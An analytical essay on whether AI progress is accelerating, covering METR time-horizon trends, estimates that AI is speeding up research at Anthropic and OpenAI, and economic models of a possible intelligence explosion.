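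A deeper problem with both scales is that, as Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability*, nobody has a measure of AI capability with equal steps, like degrees on a thermometer. A higher score is good evidence that a model is better, but poor evidence of how much better. Epoch AI's straight line would hide an acceleration if a point at 160 represents a bigger gain in real ability than a point at 130, or a slowdown if it represents a smaller one.

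Some of the earlier growth in AI time horizons was easier to achieve than it looked. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without the usual assumption that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Tasks that take people two minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This doesn't account for the recent growth, because the best models' horizons are now far beyond 30 minutes, in a range where Fithian finds that the usual assumption holds fairly well.

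### From sixteen hours to a working year

An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, from March 2026, had a horizon of at least 16 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 125 times as long, or about seven doublings. The horizon would reach a working year in spring 2028 if it doubled every 105 days, and in spring 2030 if it doubled every seven months.

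The November update offers a partial check. The time horizon rose from 16 hours in March to a 40-hour week with GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September. That is 1.3 doublings in six months, or one every four and a half months, which is between the two rates but nearer the faster one. The comparison is rough because 16 hours was a minimum and METR changed its tasks in between.

Sixteen hours was a minimum because the test had too few hard tasks. METR warned that measurements above that length were unreliable with the tasks it had at the time, the longest of which took people about 30 hours. When a model passes nearly everything, the estimated task length at which it would fail half the time depends on very few tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Measured from GPT-5's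 horizon six months earlier, that interval alone allows a doubling time from five weeks to five months. The newer, longer tasks should help, but some of their human times are estimates, since few people will spend months on a task to provide a baseline.

The choice of a 50% success rate matters just as much. Todd gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of 14 hours at 50% (before METR's correction to 12) and only one hour at 80%. If METR's curve held at higher rates, the 95% horizon would be three or four minutes. METR doesn't publish horizons for very high success rates because measuring them would require many more short tasks, and any broken tasks could skew the results. It expects these horizons to follow a similar trend, in which case requiring more reliability would delay the date when AI reaches a given horizon without changing the slope of the trend. In comments on *METR Time Horizons*, some readers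 argued that the 80% horizon had already fallen behind the 50% trend in early 2026, but they had data from only a handful of models.

The reliability people need depends on how much harm a failure would do. A programmer who can run automated tests and undo a bad change may be happy with an agent that fails half the time, but somebody steering a large ship would not be.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. They come with full instructions and a clear test of success, whereas people's jobs often depend on earlier conversations or on knowing what a customer wants. In METR's studies, agents did worse on messier tasks, and they scored substantially lower when people judged the whole piece of work than when automatic tests did the grading.

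Naam (2026) makes the sharpest criticism along these lines in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, comparing projections with new data on how OpenAI and Google use AI for their own work. Converting scores on the capabilities index into METR's units gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026. Naam says this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which makes the internal horizons about 12 and 9 minutes respectively.

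Those ratios overstate the gap somewhat, because they compare the best model anywhere with the ones each company was using. With matching models, the ratios fall to 33 and 41. The 26.7 hours is also a conversion rather than a measurement. Critics have told Naam that the index may be the wrong starting point and that Anthropic may be far ahead. Still, a factor of 33 is too large to be noise.

The starting point makes a large difference to the date on which AI reaches a working year:

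| Starting point | Doublings to 2,000 hours | At 105 days each | At seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours at 50% (Mythos Preview, March 2026) | 7 | 2028 | 2030 |
| 40 hours at 50% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | 5.6 | 2028 | About the start of 2030 |
| 1 hour at 80% (Opus 4.6, February 2026) | 11 | 2029 | 2032 |
| 12 minutes at 80% (OpenAI's internal work, autumn 2026) | 13.3 | 2030 | 2034 |

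Even in the last row, the horizon on real work reaches a working year within about eight years, but only if it doubles as fast as the horizon on METR's tasks. Naam says it is growing more slowly, so the gap is widening. By his account, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections imply.

### From long software tasks to all tasks

Success at year-long software projects would not show that AI could do equally long tasks in other fields. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but from very different starting levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If the lagging fields improve at the same rate, a thousandfold difference would delay them by ten doublings, or about three years at the recent pace and six at the slower one.

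Work that depends on judgment is the hardest test of that assumption. In its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers scored none of them as useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Two tasks can't establish a trend, and models might improve at both next year. But designing evaluations is part of AI research, so the models are weak at some of the work that forecasters expect to be automated first.

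### The case for and against following the line

One reason to take the trend seriously is that the horizon has grown exponentially since 2019, even though companies changed how they improve their models. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project called METR's graph "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Growth in the capabilities index sped up in the same period, but the two measures are not fully independent because both consist largely of tasks with checkable answers.

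The trend has also continued despite a good argument that it would slow. Much of the progress since 2024 came from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers can be checked. Companies at first used little of their computing power for this, so they could increase it very quickly. If it took up 1% of training compute, they could raise it fiftyfold before it took up half, but after that it could grow only as fast as the total. For this reason, *METR Time Horizons* predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. METR's doubling time showed no sign of one by November 2026, though 2027 is still to come.

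Some people expect the line to curve upwards instead. Suppose an agent has a fixed chance each hour of making a mistake it can't recover from. Halving that chance doubles its horizon, and an agent that caught all its own mistakes would have no limit. Todd describes a common version of this idea, in which the planning and error-correction that an agent needs for tasks of several weeks should also carry it through tasks of several months. One of his readers objected that junior programmers who can build a feature in a few weeks can't necessarily lead a project with a million lines of code. The data fit the objection better. If the chance of failure per hour were fixed, an agent with a 14-hour horizon at a 50% success rate would have a horizon of about four and a half hours at 80%, but Opus 4.6 had a horizon of only one hour at 80%. Long tasks seem to require some abilities that short ones don't,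 as well as greater reliability.

The best argument against extrapolating the trend in time horizons to superintelligence is that the trend could continue without leading there. A model could finish year-long programming projects and still be unable to tell which projects are worth starting. The time horizon would then rise to 2,000 hours and beyond while AI remained a very productive assistant. No measurement so far rules this out, since none of the benchmarks behind the two trends was built to detect superintelligence.

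The case for continued growth on checkable tasks over the next two or three years is strong, because the inputs are still growing and the main measurement errors shift the dates by months. The case for extending the trend to all cognitive tasks is much weaker. Naam found a gap between time horizons on benchmarks and those inside AI companies. If the gap stays at a factor of 33, or about five doublings, it would delay real-world ability by a year and a half at the recent pace and by three years at the slower one. If it keeps widening, as he reports, the benchmark trend will become less and less useful for predicting when AI can do the work itself.

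## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI companies now use their own models for much of the work of building the next ones. If this makes research faster, capability could rise more quickly than past trends suggest. The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic. METR concluded in November 2026 that the company's models were probably improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind that conclusion, and some researchers doubt that AI caused so much of the speedup.

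"Faster" can refer to a single task, a researcher's work as a whole, or progress on the AI models. Suppose AI lets a researcher write programs twelve times as fast, but programming takes up only half the week. The other half takes as long as ever, so the researcher finishes a week's work about 1.85 times as fast. This factor is called the labour uplift. Progress on a company's models will speed up by less than that, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and working faster doesn't give them any more of it.

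### What agents do at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how the company's research staff use agents. By mid-August, agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Before June, their total running time had been less than the staff's working time. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000.

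Hours and dollars measure effort, including effort spent on bad ideas, so OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but someone had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

OpenAI says it has reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have a full automated researcher by March 2028.

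In a November follow-up, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI found that agents completed 46% of delegated two-to-four-hour tasks without help, up from 23% in March. Results varied a lot by type of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded 79% of the time at checking training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model).

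The success rate doubled in well under a year, which is fast progress, but it is still much lower than METR's time horizons would suggest. GPT-6 Astra succeeds about half the time at METR tasks that take people a working week, whereas OpenAI's agents succeed about half the time at research tasks that take people an afternoon. The comparison is imperfect because researchers choose what to delegate. The success rate will understate progress if they delegate harder tasks as agents improve, and overstate it if they learn to avoid the tasks that agents get wrong.

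Other evidence suggests that agents are useful. Fewer OpenAI researchers now ask colleagues for technical support, and one team has stopped holding its help sessions. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI also had much more computing power than in 2025, so the increase can't be attributed to agents alone. People still set the research priorities, and very little of what agents produced was high-level planning.

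In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain, since it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, all the standard economic models he tried imply a labour uplift above two. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. The assumption about quality is doubtful, because software maintainers would reject much of the code that AI writes.

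### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

More code and more experiments don't necessarily produce better models sooner, so METR tried to measure directly whether Anthropic's models were improving faster. Between 12 August and 29 October, a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

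METR's main measurement is that Anthropic's internal capabilities index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 until then (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, Anthropic makes about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at its earlier pace.

This estimate depends heavily on scores for unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone could argue from the public models alone that Claude Mythos Preview was a one-time jump and that progress otherwise continued at its old rate. METR also included models that only Anthropic's employees had used, dating each model by when most employees got access to it. These models fit a lasting change in the trend better than a single jump, and they raised the estimate to 1.9 from the figure of about 1.7 that Anthropic had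 published earlier.

The confidence interval makes the result look more precise than it is. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about the distribution of task difficulty, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean almost no change. The estimates depend on these assumptions because there is no capability scale with equal steps.

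Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later progress look steeper than it was, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Anthropic may instead optimise more heavily for the benchmarks it uses internally.

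Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though the team would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times. The estimate still surprised some experts. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz. The AI Futures Project has since used METR's findings to move its forecasts earlier.

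Anthropic's own figures were already close to METR's. In an August report, the company said AI was making its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, 2026). Brinsa adds that a private version of the report had a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low.

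### Why METR credits AI

METR guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI, though it calls this judgment substantially uncertain. On the simplest reading, if progress is now twice as fast, it would have been 1.2 times as fast without AI's help. METR also thinks that other factors probably played a large role when progress first sped up in late 2025.

METR is more confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. A bigger training run was an obvious explanation for the jump, because Mythos Preview appeared to belong to a new, larger class of models. If that had been the cause, progress might have slowed again once training compute returned to its usual trend.

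The staff interviewed had no consensus on how much of the acceleration was due to AI. One Anthropic researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". So if AI is causing most of the acceleration, it is doing so mainly by helping people.

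In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it made the redactions to withhold information that could help other developers go faster. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up the company's research.

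METR's judgment still deserves more weight than an AI company's account of its own progress, because METR chose its own methods and could have published a lower number. But METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even readers who fully trust METR can't treat the 80% as a measurement.

### How much faster would researchers have to be?

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how large a labour uplift would be needed to double the pace of progress. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Her answer is about ten, and she gets there as follows:

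1. Of the two sources of growth in effective compute, more training compute and better algorithms, AI that helps researchers speeds up only the algorithms. Suppose that each source normally contributes one unit of growth a year, for a total of two. To double the total to four while training compute still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three. Algorithmic progress therefore has to become three times as fast. If algorithms normally contribute more than half of the growth, a smaller speedup is enough, and Cotra uses a range of two to three.
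2. Researchers find better algorithms by combining labour with computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that both matter equally, in what economists call a Cobb-Douglas model. The rate of algorithmic progress is then proportional to √(labour × experimental compute). With no extra computing power, quadrupling labour only doubles the rate. A speedup of two to three therefore requires four to nine times as much labour.
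3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so each new improvement takes more work than the last. The uplift then has to keep growing just to maintain the faster pace. Because Anthropic's progress has been fast for several months, Cotra raises her estimate to about ten.

Cotra compares having ten times the labour to a time warp in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day that passes outside. Ten times the staff would get less done, because they would have to spend more time explaining things to one another and waiting for one another's results.

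The same calculation can run in the other direction, from labour uplift to overall progress. The table assumes that algorithms and training compute normally contribute equally to growth, and it leaves out the third step:

| Labour uplift from AI | Speedup in algorithmic progress | Speedup in overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 3 | 2 |
| 12 | 3.5 | 2.2 |

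Even a large uplift has a fairly modest effect on overall progress. This makes METR's estimate more striking if it is right, but also harder to believe, because AI would have to be helping researchers enormously. Cotra's calculation can't show that it is, because she assumes that AI has doubled the pace of progress and works out what else would have to be true. If progress has really sped up by the factor of 1.4 that METR finds when it includes all developers, an uplift of about threefold is enough to explain the acceleration, even if AI caused all of it.

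### Are Anthropic's researchers twelve times faster?

Cotra has one piece of direct evidence for a tenfold uplift. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees used emoji reactions to estimate how much the most capable internal model sped up their own work. The average answer in October was about twelvefold. Cotra thinks this matches her estimate surprisingly well, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

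METR was right to be cautious, because people estimating how much AI helps them may think mainly of the tasks where it helps most. METR (2026) looked at 5,305 records of seven of its staff members working in January with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It had an AI model estimate how long each task would have taken without AI and compared that with the time people spent. The savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold, depending on the person. The top of that range resembles the Slack answers, but the range covers only tasks that people had chosen to do with Claude Code, and the rest of their week may have gone no faster.

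People report smaller gains when asked broader questions about how AI affects their work. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked people how AI had changed both the speed of their work and its value. The median estimate for speed was 3 times, while the median estimates for value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. Value may rise less than speed because some of the tasks people do faster are ones they wouldn't have bothered to do without AI. Respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected it to be 2.5 times as valuable in March 2027. Anthropic's staff have better models than most respondents did, but the gap between two and twelve is large.

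Experiments are more reliable than asking people, but they have become difficult to run. METR pays programmers $50 an hour to do tasks of their own choosing and lets them use AI on only some of the tasks. More and more programmers refuse to take part because they would have to do half their work without AI, and METR (2026) found that 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks they didn't want to do without it. The experiment misses many of the people and tasks that AI helps most, so it probably underestimates how much AI speeds up programmers.

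*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) makes the best argument that the reported uplift is too high. Tadepalli had largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier article, where he used an uplift of seven. He has since calculated that, at this level, Anthropic would rather lose either 98% of its researchers or 91% of its computing power for experiments than give up its frontier models. He suspects Anthropic's researchers would disagree with both comparisons.

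The 98% figure assumes that the number of researchers needed to match a speedup grows with the square of that speedup. A sevenfold speedup is then equivalent to having 49 times as many researchers, so a company with AI could keep one researcher in 49, or about 2%, and do as well as it would with all of them and no AI. By the same rule, the twelvefold speedup in the Slack polls would let Anthropic lose more than 99% of its researchers and still do as well as its full staff would without AI. Its models would then nearly be Superhuman AI Researchers, which seems inconsistent with METR's finding that AI still can't make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

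This objection is strong but not decisive, because the rule may hold only for small changes in staff. Even if AI made every researcher seven times as fast, most of them might still be needed to decide what to try, and losing 98% of them would then severely slow research.

OpenAI has asked its own researchers a similar question. The median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model. Tadepalli calculates that either answer implies a speedup of only about 1.3 times. If 60% of the staff with frontier AI can match the full team with GPT-5.2, the newer models are equivalent to having 1.67 times as many people, and the square root of 1.67 is 1.29.

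That figure is probably too low for the total uplift, because the comparison is with GPT-5.2 rather than with no AI. Researchers who already worked 1.5 times as fast with GPT-5.2, for example, would now be about twice as fast as they would be without AI. The survey also covered OpenAI, whose researchers may benefit less than Anthropic's. But the form of the question is a real improvement on the Slack polls. Having to give up colleagues or computing power makes people think about all of their work, and they don't have to produce a multiple from nowhere. (Tadepalli also suspects that someone who happily reports being 12 times as productive might hesitate to say "1,100% more productive".)

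Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had set out a similar test in April, when Anthropic said that Mythos Preview made its employees four times as productive. Under that test, the labour uplift is truly fourfold only if Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI and having employees who had no AI but did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. Greenblatt, who wrote the essay, considered that very unlikely at the time.

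### More computing power for experiments

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute. Tadepalli points out that it did not rule out faster growth in experimental compute, which companies need to try ideas on a smaller scale before a main training run. Using a model of Greenblatt's, he calculates that if experimental compute grew at twice its trend level, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast, even if the help AI gives researchers did not change.

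Cotra's model gives a similar result. Labour and experimental compute are interchangeable in her formula, so twice as much compute as expected would halve the uplift needed to double progress, from 9x to 4.5x. That is still large, but much closer to what people report in surveys.

Tadepalli has a good reason to expect such growth. Faster researchers have more ideas to test, so a company whose researchers speed up should give them more computing power. He thinks experimental compute probably explains about as much of the acceleration as AI's help does. OpenAI's experience in August suggests that demand for experimental compute can be high. When new security rules restricted work on GPT-6 Astra, the number of processors allocated to that class of model fell by 59% in a week, but work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity.

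This is still an inference about what Anthropic should have done, because Tadepalli doesn't have the company's computing figures. METR saw internal data on computing power and still attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The two explanations also overlap. If Anthropic gave researchers more computing power because AI had made them more productive, AI indirectly caused the extra experiments. Those experiments count as part of AI's effect when estimating what would happen without AI, but not when estimating how much faster the researchers themselves have become.

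### Google DeepMind's return

Tadepalli thinks Google DeepMind is a counterexample to the idea that better internal models give a company a large enough research advantage to pull ahead. Six months earlier, its public models were far behind those of Anthropic and OpenAI, and he no longer considered it a serious competitor. By November, its Gemini 4 models were among the best on many benchmarks, although he knew of no sign that it had better models internally. He also thinks DeepMind's published results on automating research look closer to OpenAI's than to METR's description of Anthropic.

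This is weaker evidence than the survey answers. Google may have caught up by using more computing power or releasing a model that had been in development for a long time. Anthropic and OpenAI could also still be ahead with unreleased models, as Tadepalli acknowledges. Even a twofold speedup would take time to show up. Over six months, it would give a company only six extra months of progress at the old rate, which a rival could make up with one good model. DeepMind's return does count against the idea that AI-assisted research has already given the other two companies an unbeatable lead.

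### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

AI is very likely speeding up some AI research. The share of afternoon-length tasks that agents at OpenAI complete without help has doubled since March, and researchers at both companies say they can try ideas they would once have skipped.

Anthropic's models have probably also been improving faster since October 2025, though this is less certain. A speedup between 1.4 and 2 fits most of the public evidence, but METR's lowest estimate is 1.1, and every estimate depends on tasks with clear answers. The evidence for the industry as a whole is weaker, because METR examined only one company in this depth and its estimate of 1.4 for all developers includes Anthropic.

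AI's share of the acceleration is the least certain part. A labour uplift of two to five times seems the most reasonable reading of the surveys. METR's respondents reported an uplift of two in March, when models were weaker, while five allows for Anthropic's better internal models but gives little weight to the Slack polls. On Cotra's simple assumptions, that range would make overall progress about 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast. METR's central figures imply that AI makes progress about 1.8 times as fast. On the same assumptions, that would require a labour uplift of nearly seven, even before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find.

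The evidence METR couldn't publish may well support its higher figure. Anthropic could narrow the disagreement by disclosing how much its experimental compute has grown since October 2025. If the growth stayed on trend, Tadepalli's main alternative explanation would fail. If it doubled relative to the trend, AI could have had a large effect without making anyone ten times as fast.

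## Could faster AI research lead to superintelligence?

AI can speed up AI research without setting off a runaway process. Once agents have taken over the work they do well, progress might continue at a faster but steady pace. It would keep accelerating only if each improvement made the next one arrive sooner. That depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find, and on how much researchers can achieve without more computing power. To be superintelligent, an AI that excelled at AI research would still have to become excellent at everything else.

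### The argument for an intelligence explosion

I. J. Good's argument from 1965 is short:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.

I. J. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow once a machine could design a better machine. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) points out that this implicitly assumes the better machine can design one that is better still, and so on.

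The philosopher David Chalmers gave a more careful version in 2010. He wrote "AI+" for a system more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far above the most intelligent person as that person is above a mouse. His premises are:

1. There will be human-level AI before long.
2. If there is human-level AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

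Chalmers concluded that there will be superintelligence, which he called "AI++", before too long. He allowed for "defeaters" that could prevent this, such as a disaster or a decision not to build these systems.

The third premise needs the most support, because AI could keep improving itself forever without becoming much more capable. If each machine designs a successor 10% more capable than itself, the machine after fifty generations is more than a hundred times as capable as the original. But if the gain halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, no machine is ever more than about 21% more capable than the original. Chalmers therefore assumed that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Good's argument depends on a similar assumption, which economists have tried to test.

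### A model of the feedback loop

The feedback loop has two halves, as *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes it: better AI enlarges the research workforce, and the larger workforce builds better AI. Most models of it adapt a theory of economic growth that Charles Jones published in 1995. Let *A* be the level of AI software, measured by how much useful work it gets out of a given amount of computing power. A simple version of the model is:

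growth rate of A ∝ (labour^a × compute^(1−a))^λ × A^(−β)

- *a* is the importance of research labour relative to computing power for experiments.
- λ allows for duplicated effort. If it is below 1, twice as much research at the same time produces less than twice the progress.
- β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

Now suppose AI does all the research labour and computing power is fixed. Doubling *A* then doubles the labour, because the same chips can do twice as much research. The growth rate becomes proportional to *A*^(*a*λ − β), so growth speeds up if *a*λ is greater than β and slows down if it is smaller.

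Take *a*λ = 0.6. If β is 0.5, each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.1, an increase of 7%. If β is 0.7, each doubling multiplies it by 2^−0.1, a decrease of 7%. Starting from software that becomes three times as efficient a year, the model gives:

| | β = 0.5 (accelerating) | β = 0.6 (steady) | β = 0.7 (fading) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total gain after one year | 3.2-fold | 3-fold | 2.8-fold |
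| Total gain after three years | 55-fold | 27-fold | 17-fold |
| Time to a thousandfold gain | 4.5 years | 6.3 years | 9.1 years |

With β = 0.5, the formula reaches infinity after about nine years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this. An infinite result means something the model leaves out, such as a physical limit, must slow the growth before then.

The first row matters more for detecting an explosion, because after a year the accelerating and fading cases differ by little more than a tenth, while published estimates of how fast AI software improves range from threefold to tenfold a year. An explosion close to the threshold could therefore begin without anyone being able to tell. The fading case is still fast, and its thousandfold gain in nine years might be enough for superintelligence.

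### Is the loop strong enough?

Nobody knows λ or β very well, but their ratio is easier to estimate. When progress is steady, growth in research effort exactly makes up for ideas getting harder to find, and λ/β equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates that efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, which gives a ratio of 1.07. This means each doubling of research effort has brought slightly more than one doubling of efficiency.

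He compares this with earlier estimates from several kinds of software. If labour were the only input to research, any return above 1 would be enough for an explosion:

| Software | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Running AI models (Tadepalli's own estimate) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision, one estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer vision, another estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
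| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but past progress also relied on fast-growing computing power for experiments. If labour and computing power matter equally, as Cotra assumes, and both grew at the same rate, the return to labour alone halves once computing power stops growing. The threshold in the table would then rise from 1 to 2, and every central estimate would be below it.

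Economists call the ease of replacing one input with another the elasticity of substitution. The formula above sets it at 1, a middle value. At a much higher value, enough AI researchers could make up for a shortage of experiments, perhaps by choosing them more carefully. At a value near zero, more labour is useless without more computing power, and vice versa.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to estimate this elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Its baseline model suggests that labour can readily replace computing power. Its other model, which accounts for the fact that useful experiments may have to grow along with the largest models, puts the elasticity near zero. The same data can thus support either an explosion or a hard limit, depending on whether small experiments reliably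 show what will work in large models.

Tadepalli leaves experimental compute out of his model and instead questions an assumption in many growth models, that enough weak researchers can substitute for a strong one. In his example, these growth models imply that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work it gets from each chip on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress, while improving capability alone means a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more tasks.

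He estimates growth in capability from METR's time horizons and finds that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work still left to people. After three doublings, people would do only about 6% of what they do now. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because he assumes the remaining work is hard for AI only because it takes a long time. Choosing a good experiment, for example, may take an expert five minutes, but an agent that can program for a week may still be unable to do it.

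An explosion occurs in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. He stresses that 49% isn't the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose for uncertain inputs. Efficiency is the only obstacle in 37% of the simulations, and capability is the only obstacle in 7%. Knowing the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty, more than knowing everything else in the model.

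*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) compares the feedback loop with what AI company staff report. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index. Based on past growth, research effort must then double to double efficiency again. The loop can therefore sustain itself if each point on the index raises research productivity by roughly 15%.

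Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure at 9%. They spread the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in April over the 16 points of progress since early 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code. They think the fourfold gain is very likely too high, so the true figure could be lower. They conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but is getting stronger.

That conclusion depends on efficiency tripling each year. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate of tenfold, which would lower the threshold to about 7% per point, below their figure of 9%. But if AI had only doubled productivity, the gain would be about 4% per point, below the threshold under either estimate. Here too, the speed at which algorithms improve is among the most important unknowns, and AI companies could measure it.

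More recent figures are inconclusive. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in April and a twelvefold gain in October, a period in which the index would have risen by about 7 points if it stayed on trend. If those reports are accurate, the gain grew by 17% per point, just above the threshold. But if labour is only half of what research needs, the figure is 8%. Both calculations also rely on comparing two informal surveys, neither of which is reliable.

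In a July note for METR (2026), two of the paper's co-authors, who work there, list several things that could cause an acceleration to fade, including shortages of data, training compute and experiments. They did not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming and concluded that they could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration". *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) describes another possibility, in which AI can make only the easy research improvements. Progress would jump as agents made these, then slow again when only the difficult ones remained.

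So far, this section has treated computing power as fixed. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) lets it grow, because more capable AI raises economic output and part of that output pays for more research. Research in one field can also help another, as when better software helps engineers design better chips. In the paper's simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of research elsewhere leads to infinite growth within six years. This can happen even if the feedback loop in software alone is too weak to produce explosive growth. However, the simulation assumes that software research is fully automated, which companies are still far from achieving, and chip factories take years to build.

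These estimates suggest that self-sustaining acceleration is possible, but its likelihood is very uncertain. The central figures are close to the threshold, and reasonable changes to one or two assumptions move them across it.

### Superintelligence within a year?

METR found that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in pace. Cotra writes that if this acceleration compounds, the "naive extrapolation" implies superintelligence within a year. She reasons that better AI will speed up researchers even more, which will bring still better AI sooner.

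An idealised example shows how compounding can produce such a date. Suppose AI takes a year to double the pace of progress, and each further doubling takes the same amount of progress as the first. The next doubling then takes six months, the one after that three months, and so on, so all the remaining doublings fit into a single year.

Cotra's own formula suggests that compounding would be harder than that. A ninefold speedup of researchers doubles the overall pace of progress, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Doubling the pace again, to four times the original, would take a 49-fold speedup, because AI labour does not add training or experimental compute. A further doubling would take a speedup of about 225-fold. AI might improve enough to provide these speedups, but one doubling is weak evidence that another will follow, let alone that it will come faster.

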